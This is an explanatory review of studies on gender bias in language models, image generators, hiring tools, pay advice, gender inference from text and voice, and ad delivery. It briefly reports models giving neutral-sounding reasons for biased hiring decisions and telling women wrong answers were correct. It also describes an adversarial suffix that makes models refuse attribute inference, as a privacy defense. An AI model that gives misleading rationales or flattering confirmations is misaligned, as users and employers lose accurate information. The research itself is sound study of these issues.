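Models also seem to detect some tests more easily than others. They refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists, which look like a harmless puzzle. The stereotype also had much more influence when GPT-4 had to divide science and humanities between a woman and a man than when Bai and colleagues asked it about one student at a time. In the single-student version, its agreement that a female student should study science was 91%, close to the 100% for humanities.

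Bai and colleagues suspect that developers' training suppresses blatant statements but leaves the underlying associations in place, though they did not examine the models' internals closely enough to establish this. They found that GPT-4's associations predicted its decisions. Each extra unit of association score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a stereotyped decision. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, and the decisions concerned the same ideas as the word associations, so it may have just stayed consistent with the list it had written. The researchers acknowledge that matching the tasks so closely limits what the result shows about real use. Experiments on hiring and pay test that more directly.

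### Who appears in the stories

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* found that women were overrepresented in stories written by ten models. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, three sizes of Gemma 2, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three versions of Gemini 1.5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The order of the occupations, from most female to most male, was still stereotyped. The researchers compared it with two other rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 across the models. Agreement with US labor statistics was lower for every model, ranging from 0.34 to 0.66.

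These two findings are compatible, because a model could depict 60% of carpenters and 99% of nurses as women and still rank the two jobs in the stereotyped order. The claim that models follow stereotypes more than reality is less certain, because the gap is small for some models (0.57 against 0.54 for GPT-4o) and the ratings date from 2003, twenty years before the labor statistics.

The researchers suspect that the extra women come from the training that developers use to make models helpful and inoffensive. GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of that training, made 82% of its main characters men. But it is also much older and learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

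Stories about animals gave almost the opposite result. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a line in which an animal says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. They collected 23,800 stories about bears, birds, cats, dogs, mice, pigs and rabbits, and classified each animal by its pronouns. The last column of the table combines animals called "it" or "they" with those given no pronoun.

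| Author of the stories | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

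Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, but this compares the models' stories from all four settings with a survey in which people wrote only about the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female and 31.6% were male. For the river setting alone, the models created female animals about a fifth as often as people did, and male animals somewhat less often. Among animals with a gender, 92% were male in the models' river stories and 75% in people's. The people surveyed were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, and may not be typical writers.

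In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories about animals* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, hypothesizes that AI companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias and have nearly erased female characters as a result. The differences between models support only part of this. GPT-5.1 used neutral language less than people did and had the most male characters. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, and about 22% of its gendered animals were female, the highest proportion of the six models. The study does not show that neutral language causes the shortage of female characters, though such language can hide one, as in Mistral's stories, where nine of 4,200 animals were female, all of them cats.

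The September 2026 study *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* found that models leaned more male when they wrote about jobs and household roles than when they answered questions about them. It covered GPT-5.1, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 24B and three models adapted to local languages: Sarvam-M, UlizaLlama3 and N-ATLaS. For the five general models, the average male share was 44% when the researchers asked who usually does each role and 66% in the generated media. For cooks, it rose from 16% to 79%. The 44% and 16% figures are approximate because the researchers converted them from a five-point scale.

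The shift toward men was four to six times as large when models wrote in Hindi or Yoruba as when they wrote in English about the same country. Writing in Swahili roughly doubled the shift, while writing in Hausa made no difference. In English, the shift was small and not statistically significant for India, Kenya and Nigeria, so a test only in English would probably have missed it.

The researchers think their results differ from those of *More Women, Same Stereotypes* because their prompts specified a nationality and often a local language, and because the two teams identified gender differently, but they didn't test this. Training data may also have influenced the results. The only one of the eight models to shift toward women was UlizaLlama3, which its developers had fine-tuned on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers.

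Counting characters also misses differences in what they do. For *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Claude families for bedtime stories, changing only whether the listener was a daughter or a son. They analyzed 62,873 stories from prompts that evenly covered 35 countries and 12 storytellers, such as mothers and uncles. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency (acting and achieving) than stories for daughters, and 6.7% fewer about communion (warmth and connection). They also had 18.9% more words for assertiveness and 14.4% fewer for sociability.

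The differences are consistent but small. Agency words rose from about 32 to 35 per 1,000, which adds roughly half a word to a 200-word story, too little for a parent to notice. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance between agency and communion words shifted in the same direction. But GPT-4.1 mainly used fewer communion words for sons, while Gemma 3 12B mainly used more agency words. Word counts are an imperfect guide to how a story reads. When three people compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgments matched the counts better for some qualities than for others.

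### Occupations in generated images

A story can call someone "the doctor" throughout without giving a gender, but viewers will usually see the person in a picture of a doctor as a woman or a man. It is therefore harder for an image generator to leave gender unstated, as over half of the animal stories did. Researchers can test an image generator by requesting many pictures of the same occupation and having people label the perceived gender.

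Bianchi and colleagues audited text-to-image generators in *Easily accessible text-to-image generation amplifies demographic stereotypes at large scale* (2023), which *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* cites. They found that the generators amplified stereotypes rather than just repeating them. Developers have since replaced those generators, so the finding is a reason for concern about generated images but doesn't show how often the generators of December 2026 produce stereotypes.

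### Gender guesses from health records

Stereotypes can also affect what a model infers about a real person. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) had models guess patients' gender from 958 patient notes from a French hospital, on a scale from 1 (female) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (male). The researchers first removed the signs of gender from the notes, for example by replacing "infirmière" (a female nurse) with "infirmier/infirmière", but kept facts such as occupation, marital status and tobacco use.

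The bias score is the typical distance from 4, calculated as a root mean square so that confident guesses count more. It ranges from −3 to 3 and is positive if the model tends to guess "male" and negative if it tends to guess "female". Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25, meaning it confidently guessed "male" for most patients, although only 52% were men. Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65. The two Qwen2.5 models, at 7B and 72B, mostly avoided guessing. The other models were Mistral 7B v0.3, Mistral Small 24B and three medical models, OpenBioLLM, Med42 and HuatuoGPT. The medical models were slightly more biased than the general models they were adapted from.

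Most models associated manual workers with men, and homemakers, clerical employees and service employees with women. Nine young adults at a French university read 100 of the notes and made similar associations, although four preferred neutral answers.

The score counts every guess as bias, even a sensible one. A retired construction worker in France is probably a man, and a cautious 5 for that patient would reflect how often such patients are men. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to defend, because a model that used the facts well would have guessed "female" far more often. Ngo and colleagues also show how gender errors can matter in medicine with the example of a model that suggested menstrual problems as a diagnosis for a patient recorded as male.

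### Are the tests valid?

WinoBias and BBQ are public, so their items have probably entered the training data of newer models. A model that has seen thousands of BBQ questions with "not known" as the answer may have learned the format rather than a general caution about stereotypes. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing new items. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* cites a 2023 experiment with sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be either person, and language models often chose the person who fit the stereotype. Researchers can also ask for open-ended stories, because the prompt doesn't reveal that gender is the subject. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected that developers had not prepared for them. These remedies are temporary, since researchers publish their new prompts too.

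A more serious objection is that test scores may not predict behavior in use. Muthukumarana and colleagues report that Lum and colleagues (2025) compared standard bias measures with realistic tasks, including bedtime stories, and found no significant correlation. If that holds generally, parents and teachers who chose the model with the best score on a short test could not rely on getting the least stereotyped stories.

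Bai and colleagues reply that earlier studies often compared association tests with tasks on unrelated content, and that associations do predict decisions when both concern the same stereotype. Ngo and colleagues argue that having a model guess gender from real patient notes is informative about medical use, even though no doctor would request it. These replies support tests that closely match the intended use more than they support general tests. Both studies used tasks that the researchers designed, and neither observed a model in use in a workplace or clinic.

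Some users of the older tests claim more for them than their creators did. Zhao and colleagues wrote that WinoBias can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias. Parrish and colleagues warned that a bias score near zero on BBQ reflects only 25 question templates in each category. Anthropic still included BBQ in its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5. It also found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed similarly to its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity. Such a result can help detect whether a model has become worse on explicit questions, but it doesn't rule out implicit associations like those GPT-4 showed after passing BBQ.

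Many tests also assume American English and American stereotypes. *BharatBBQ* (2025) and *PakBBQ* (2025) adapt the question format to India and Pakistan. Such adaptation takes more than translation. In a pronoun test translated into Spanish, for example, grammar can reveal the answer, because "ella es" ("she is") requires the feminine "ingeniera" (engineer), whatever the model associates with engineering.

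Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, avoided this by leaving two blanks and offering complete pairs, such as "él" with "ingeniero" or "ella" with "ingeniera". Sun built 12,000 items on gender, race and religion from Reddit posts that people had written in English, Spanish, French or German, and tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered every item ten times. If X of the ten answers were stereotyped, the score was

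2 × |X − 5| ÷ 10,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when all ten answers agree. For gender, the average was 0.247 in English, 0.250 in French, 0.285 in German and 0.310 in Spanish.

Ten coin flips would score 0.246 on average, so the English and French figures look like chance. But those figures average very different models. In English, the three open models scored about 0.31 and the three commercial ones about 0.18. The formula also ignores direction, so a model that made every engineer a woman would score 1, the same as one that made every engineer a man. Sun's items solve the translation problem, but the higher Spanish score shows only that the models chose more consistently in Spanish, not that their choices were more stereotyped.

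## How a stereotype reaches one person through hiring, pay and advice

Suppose Sara applies to the firm in the earlier example, which had hired 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. She knows about the vacancy only because she saw an advertisement, and gender can affect who is shown it. The firm's software extracts the text of her résumé, a model scores it, and the software ranks her against the other applicants. A recruiter reads the top-ranked applications, and everyone else gets a rejection email. Sara never learns her score or what lowered it.

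### Why deleting the gender field does not remove gender

The firm has deleted the gender column from its records. Suppose that its managers had chosen purely by gender, hiring 60% of the men and 30% of the women whatever else was in their files. Suppose also that 40 of the women and 10 of the men had a career gap, and that 50 of the women and 10 of the men had volunteered at a school. If the two features are unrelated within each gender, the records look like this:

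| In the résumé | Women | Men | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap and school volunteering | 20 | 1 | 31% |
| Career gap only | 20 | 9 | 39% |
| School volunteering only | 30 | 9 | 37% |
| Neither | 30 | 81 | 52% |

A model trained on these records learns that both features lower a person's chances, although the managers paid no attention to either. Sara has both, so the model puts her chance at 31%, almost the same as the 30% it would give her if its input included her gender. The model also gives men with a career gap a lower chance.

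Ranking widens the difference. If the firm again wants to hire 90 people, it will take them all from the bottom row of the table, on average 24 women and 66 men. The managers had hired 30 women and 60 men, so the result is more unequal even though the model never saw anyone's gender.

Hiding names doesn't solve this problem. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a pipeline that masks personal information in each résumé and puts the rest into a standard format before scoring. Masking would hide Sara's name, but the software needs her employment dates to judge her experience, and those dates show the gap.

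Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a proxy of this kind by giving anonymized résumés one extra line that named a college alumni network. Whether the college was historically Black or mostly white was enough to bias language models' interview decisions. The experiment covered only race, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges may also differ in prestige. The best-known evidence on colleges that signal gender comes from Amazon.

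### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

In 2014, Amazon began building software to review résumés and rate candidates from one to five stars, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Its developers built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men.

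By 2015, Amazon had realized that its models were not scoring candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favored verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but could not be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

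Most of this account comes from five people who knew the project and spoke anonymously. They said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin doesn't say how large the penalty was or show that any particular woman lost a job because of it.

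Dastin's sources said that, besides being sexist, Amazon's tool often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. People who retell the case often give sexism as Amazon's only reason for dropping the tool. The case is good evidence that a model can learn gender from words in a résumé, but weak evidence about how much such tools have changed who gets hired.

### Which gender do language models favor?

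An employer can now give a résumé to a general-purpose language model and ask for a decision, without needing ten years of its own files. Researchers usually test this by submitting the same résumé under different names and comparing the answers, a method economists developed to study human employers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 13 models for gender bias with invented candidates for 6,007 real US job postings. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The researchers then compared 48,048 pairs of candidates who differed in the gender of their names. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap:

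gap = (pairs where only the man got a "yes" − pairs where only the woman did) ÷ all pairs.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, the gap was (1,750 − 827) ÷ 48,048, or 1.9 percentage points in favor of men. Ten of the twelve later models favored women, by between 0.2 and 5.8 points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, showed no significant gap.

Such a gap matters more when the model is more selective. GPT-3.5 Turbo output "yes" for 91% of candidates, so the women's rate was about 98% of the men's. Claude 3 Haiku, which had the largest gap, output "yes" for only 25%, which works out at roughly 28% of women and 22% of men. The men's rate was therefore just below four-fifths of the women's, and US regulators treat a ratio under four-fifths as a warning sign.

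In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favored women. The résumés were machine-written, so they may lack some of the cues in real ones.

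Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) got a very different result in *Who Gets the Callback?*, which tested six mid-sized open models. They gave the models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. Most models tended to choose the man, especially for better-paid jobs. The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma 2.

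When the researchers adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women half the time, most models still picked women for jobs with lower advertised pay. The pay difference was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and about 57% for Ministral. Llama 3 instead picked women for jobs that paid about 16% more.

### What might explain the disagreement

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training shifted models from favoring men to favoring women, and more recently toward neutrality. That is plausible, but their sample has only one model from 2023. Training also can't explain the whole disagreement, and something in the studies' design must matter, because Llama 3.1 8B gave different results in their study and the Indian one. It slightly favored women when it judged candidates with an education and work history, but chose "Ms. X" only 41% of the time when it had just a job advertisement.

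One likely reason is that "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" have no résumés. Gender is the only information the model has about either, so forcing it to choose brings out whatever associations it has between gender and the job. The countries and kinds of job also differed, and no one has varied these features one at a time with the same models.

Rozado's experiments better isolate the effect of comparing candidates. When the same models rated the same résumés one at a time from 1 to 10, women scored negligibly higher on average, and no individual model showed a significant difference. A slight preference can decide between two similar candidates without showing up in their ratings.

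Bias can also depend on how much context a prompt gives. Karvonen and Marks found little bias when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. They then added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12% by race or gender, even with the same warnings against discrimination. The differences consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, so an employer who read them wouldn't have noticed the bias. Editing the models' internal activations reduced bias more than the warnings did.

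In other experiments, nearly all of the effect came from names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) had five models score 60 résumés, converted to the standard Japanese format, under women's and men's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, which would matter mainly to applicants near a cut-off. The difference was significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for Llama 3.3 70B.

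Removing the name eliminated almost all of the gap, while telling the models to ignore the name and gender made little difference. However, the paired résumés were otherwise identical, so they had no career gaps or women's colleges that could reveal the candidate's gender. Removing names also led GPT-4o to refuse to answer 42% of the redacted prompts.

Details that have nothing to do with the candidates can affect a model's choice more than gender does. The models Rozado tested chose whichever candidate was listed first 63.5% of the time, a preference about twice as large as the one for women. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and order effects were about as large as the demographic differences. In a study by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, the share of women Llama 3.1 chose went from 11% to over 95% depending on whether it was told to have a disagreeable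 or an open-minded personality. Results also vary by occupation. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o slightly favored men's names on information technology résumés and, by a tiny margin, women's names on human resources résumés.

Recent models that read full résumés usually show a small preference for women, so the claim that they generally reject women is out of date. But their choices can still follow stereotypes. In Rozado's experiment, the models were more likely to choose the woman in professions where more of the workers are women (a correlation of 0.48), much as story-writing models created extra female characters but kept the stereotyped order of occupations. A man applying to be a nurse and a woman applying to be a carpenter could both do worse than the averages suggest.

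### Pay offers and salary advice

A model can favor women in hiring but men in pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models 120 real résumés from 24 fields and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what total pay to offer. Some résumés had common women's or men's names, and others had gender-neutral names followed by pronouns.

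Across the seven models, women were about 14% more likely to get the job than otherwise identical men, and the models also rated women as better qualified in nearly all of the results. Yet five of the models (GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) offered women less pay on average. The exceptions were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models are all old because the study builds on a 2024 thesis.

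The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all the industries combined. The often-quoted figure of 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man comes from the worst case, Mistral in consulting. The models answered each question without access to the others, so the lower pay offers to women were not a response to favoring them in hiring.

The researchers tried changing the prompt in two ways. They either asked the model to explain its answer or told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither change worked consistently, although both worked better on pay than on hiring. With gendered names, the hiring difference between women and men was statistically significant in two of six models under the plain prompt and in five under the diversity instruction. Asking for an explanation also made the models hire 15% to 40% fewer people,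 depending on the version of the test.

Pay also depends on what an applicant asks for. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) simulated users who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus what opening salary to request when negotiating for a junior or senior job in Denver. Each user gave a sex, an ethnicity or a migrant status, and the researchers repeated every question 30 times for each of five fields. In some cases the models suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men.

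In the study, 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) showed a significant difference. But only 40 of the 400 compared women with men, and the rest compared ethnic groups or kinds of migrant, so the overall figure doesn't measure how often Sara would get worse advice than a man. The contrast was clearer when the researchers combined characteristics. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

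When users asked whether their answer to a test question was correct, these models told women more often than men that they were right, even when they were wrong. Every significant difference was in this direction, so the models did not consistently treat women as less competent. Being told that a wrong answer is right is also a disadvantage, since the student then has no reason to correct it.

The experiment's prompts stated the user's sex, which few people do when they ask about salary. Sorokovikova and colleagues argue that an assistant with a memory of earlier conversations may already have this information, though they did not test one. The wording of a request can also change the recommended salary considerably. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), which also varied pronouns, the median recommendation from OpenAI's models differed by $7,500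 to $25,000 depending on whether the new employee or the employer was asking.

### How an applicant's writing style changes the reply

Sara may also ask a chatbot to write her cover letter. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) tested whether the style of such a request affects the quality of the result. The study used 427 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations: 200 requests for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters.

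GPT-4 rewrote each prompt in two ways. One version used more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("we", "our") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"), all of which linguists have found to be more common in women's language. In this version, a request to "compose an email" could become a suggestion to write one together. The other version left out the hedges and tag questions, replaced "we" with "I", and used neutral adjectives.

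The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, all much less capable than the systems in use in December 2026. Prompts with features more common in women's language tended to get replies that used shorter words and were easier to read. The effect was strongest for emails and job applications. For resignation letters it was weak and appeared in only some models, partly because 27 prompts are too few to detect a small difference.

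The replies were also less formal, though formality figures were published only for GPT-4. On a scale based on the mix of parts of speech, its emails scored 60.2 for the prompts with features more common in women's language and 63.1 for the others. For job applications, the scores were 66.0 and 67.7. The paper's text describes the difference for resignation letters as significant too, but the detailed results do not support this (p = 0.24). Politeness did not differ. The abstract describes the replies as shorter, but word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails.

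Van Koevering and Field argue that models do not just copy the style of the request, because the formality of a prompt explained at most 3.7% of the variation in the formality of GPT-4's emails, and less for other documents. But the difference between the two sets of replies was small, so a weak tendency to copy could still account for a good part of it.

To compare style with an explicit sign of gender, the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. The name had no significant effect on the complexity of the replies, while the effect of style remained. This is compatible with the hiring experiments, where names mattered, because the model in those experiments was judging the named person rather than writing a letter for them.

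The researchers also applied a simple classifier to the small Llama model's internal activations. It distinguished the two styles with 98.8% accuracy but identified the gender of the sign-off name with only 71.7%. They suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender. The classifier results show only that the activations encode style. A man who writes "maybe we could" would presumably get the same plain letter.

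The rewritten prompts are also somewhat unnatural. Human judges agreed that 57 of 60 rewrites asked for the same thing as the original, but they rated the versions with features more common in women's language 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the other versions and 4.37 for real prompts. Some of the effect may therefore come from odd phrasing. The effect is probably smaller on an ordinary prompt, because few real users put so many hedges and tag questions into one request.

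It is also unclear whether a plainer letter would hurt Sara, because many recruiters like clear writing. In a partial check that involved no human employers, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own letters and judged the writers equally competent in 67. It preferred the letter from the prompt without the hedges in 25 pairs and the letter from the hedged prompt in 11.

### The law on automated hiring

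In the United States, applicants can challenge hiring software under ordinary discrimination law. Gao and colleagues describe a case against Workday, which sells AI screening software to employers, as the first federal class action of this kind. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

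New York City has a more specific rule, Local Law 144, which has required bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions since July 2023. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, a category that requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so an employer can't tell from the classification alone which of them already apply.

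An audit of selection rates would show the gap at Sara's firm, where the model picked 24 of 100 women and 66 of 100 men. But the employer has no record of the chatbots Sara chose to use herself, so the audit would not include any advice they gave her to ask for less money or any plainer letter they wrote for her.

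## Inferring a person's gender and using it to choose what they see

Before Sara could apply for the job, an advertising system had to show her the vacancy. Software can infer that she is probably a woman from the traces she leaves online, such as comments, voice recordings and clicks. An advertiser, chatbot or scammer can use that guess to select an ad, a price or a message for her. A platform then delivers it, and her response becomes another trace that software can use.

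Many people state their gender when they open an account, so software doesn't always have to infer it. When it does infer gender, its errors affect every later step.

### How accurately software guesses gender

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal attributes, including gender, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The models reasoned from clues in the comments rather than recalling memorized facts about the users, so removing personal records from the training data would not have prevented this.

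Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, used similar prompts on synthetic comments. GPT-4o got 71% of the attributes right on one set and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68%. The results for gender alone come from a much older model, Llama 2 13B, which was right 79% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin flip. The 79% figure is rough because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 53 texts.

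Much simpler software can also infer gender to some extent. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted more than a million Reddit comments into embeddings and trained basic classifiers to predict seven traits of the people who wrote them. Gender was the easiest to predict. The classifiers' macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each group equal weight, was 0.254 higher for gender than the score from always guessing the larger group.

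That margin is less impressive than it looks. If half the comments are by women, always guessing "man" gives a macro-F1 of 0.33, so a margin of 0.254 raises the score to 0.59, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. The researchers had also selected the communities and traits that looked most promising in early runs.

A forum's topic was a poor guide to how much its members revealed. Gender was not especially easy to predict in forums about feminism. Forums about finance gave some of the best results across traits, partly because people there wrote things like "I'm a single male". A classifier that learns from such a comment uses information the author chose to disclose, which is a different privacy problem from inferring gender from writing style.

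### Defenses against guessing from text

Yan and colleagues tested two ways for people to protect their comments before posting them. The first finds the words that most influence a model's guess about a personal attribute, asks a model to explain how it would infer that attribute, and rewrites the revealing passages. This reduced Llama 2 13B's accuracy on gender from 79% to 53%. That is close to a coin flip, so the rewriting removed most of the information the model could use to guess gender, although the researchers treat the remaining accuracy as a weakness of the method.

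The second defense adds a string of text to the end of the comment and leaves the rest unchanged. A program tries thousands of random changes to the string until the model is likely to begin its answer with a refusal, such as "I cannot". The model's accuracy at inferring gender fell to 0%.

For gender, that zero exaggerates the protection, because an attacker who gets a refusal can still guess and be right about half the time. The researchers' stricter measure, which allows for random guesses, gave success rates of about 13% to 18% across all attributes, but most of those attributes have many more possible answers than gender. An attacker could also delete the strange string before running the model. The search needs access to the model's output probabilities, so the researchers applied it to open models but not to GPT-4o or Gemini.

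### People who do not fit the pattern

Voices can reveal gender more reliably than text. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available speech models, including Qwen3-Omni, Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3. On average, the models correctly identified the gender of 95.2% of female speakers and 83.2% of male speakers. The voices were synthetic, and the researchers acknowledge that real voices may vary more.

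Suppose an advertiser used a model with these error rates to show a vacancy only to the men in a group of 500 women and 500 men. The model would label 416 men as male and mislabel 24 women as male, so those women would also see the vacancy. The advertiser would exclude the other 476 women because of their gender, and 84 men because the model classified their voices as female.

Gender classifiers probably mislabel some people more often than others. A classifier learns average differences between men and women, so a man who writes like most of the women in its training data will tend to get the wrong label, perhaps every time he posts. The face-analysis products that Buolamwini and Gebru tested misclassified darker-skinned women most often. A system with only two labels also misclassifies every nonbinary person, whatever its reported accuracy.

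### Chatbots that adapt to a guessed user

A chatbot can use signs of a user's gender without stating a guess. For example, it might give different medical advice to a user named Emily than to one named Jack. Researchers call this implicit personalization, and how much of it they find depends heavily on how they tell the model who the user is.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues to the same identity. Four were a name or a direct statement of identity, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt, which holds the developer's background instructions. The other two were earlier conversations, written by real people or generated by a language model. They then asked 1,666 questions, including whether to see a doctor, whether a medical claim was true and what salary to request.

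The models were Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 in two sizes each, plus GPT-4o mini. The researchers looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of a task with gender, age or race:

| Cue to the user's identity | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Direct statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation by a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |

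Testing these models only with direct statements of the user's group would suggest that they treat groups differently almost everywhere, while testing them only with names in the system prompt would show almost no difference. Neither result would be a good guide to ordinary use, where a chatbot usually has the user's earlier messages as evidence. The salary experiments by Sorokovikova and colleagues stated the user's sex, so they may exaggerate the effect on ordinary users.

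The result for real conversations is also uncertain. Weeber and colleagues used five conversations per group and did not control for topic, so some differences may come from what people had discussed. Most answers stayed similar whichever cue the models received. With more than 10 million responses, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

On six of the eight tasks, the models gave nonbinary users significantly different answers than they gave women, men or both, mainly when the prompt stated the user's gender. The models could be more than 5 percentage points less accurate for nonbinary users than for men when judging whether the user was at fault in a personal dispute and when checking medical claims. The differences did not all point toward worse treatment, since the models also told nonbinary users more often that they should seek medical attention and that they could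 receive government benefits.

A model may recognize a speaker's gender without using it to choose an answer. Ambilduke and colleagues asked speech models to choose the answer that suited the speaker's voice from options that differed only in details specific to women or men. For health questions, the models chose correctly for 82.6% of female speakers but only 31.9% of male speakers, although they could usually recognize a male voice when asked. They had a similar preference for the women's answer when given only a transcript with no sign of gender, so they were mostly defaulting to that answer and making little use of the voice.

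Telling the models the speaker's gender in text made them much better at this task, but in a separate test where gender was irrelevant, it increased stereotyped choices by 4.7 percentage points for women and 3.4 for men. Stating the speaker's age had a larger effect, adding 20.1 points for elderly speakers. A developer who makes a voice assistant better at using gender could therefore also cause it to make more stereotyped choices, unless it learns when to ignore gender.

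A chatbot's guess about a user can affect later conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) discussed topics such as abortion and gun control with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, until it saved the user's views to its memory. Its answers in new chats then matched the politics those views implied, even on other subjects. The study tested two invented political profiles, not gender, but a saved note that a user is a new mother could presumably influence later answers in the same way.

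### Why job ads can reach mostly men

An online advertiser chooses an eligible audience, for instance adults in Amsterdam, and the platform chooses which of those people see the ad. The ad can therefore reach mostly men even if the advertiser did not select by gender.

Platforms usually decide which ad a person sees through an automatic auction. In a simplified example, an employer offers €1 per click for a mechanic vacancy. The platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, so showing the ad to a man is worth 2 cents and showing it to a woman is worth 1 cent. If the competing ads are worth 1.5 cents, only men see the vacancy, even though the predicted click rate for women is half that for men.

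Only people the platform classifies as men can now click on the job ad, so the platform gets no new evidence about the women who might have been interested. A woman it mistakes for a man may see the ad, but a man it mistakes for a woman won't.

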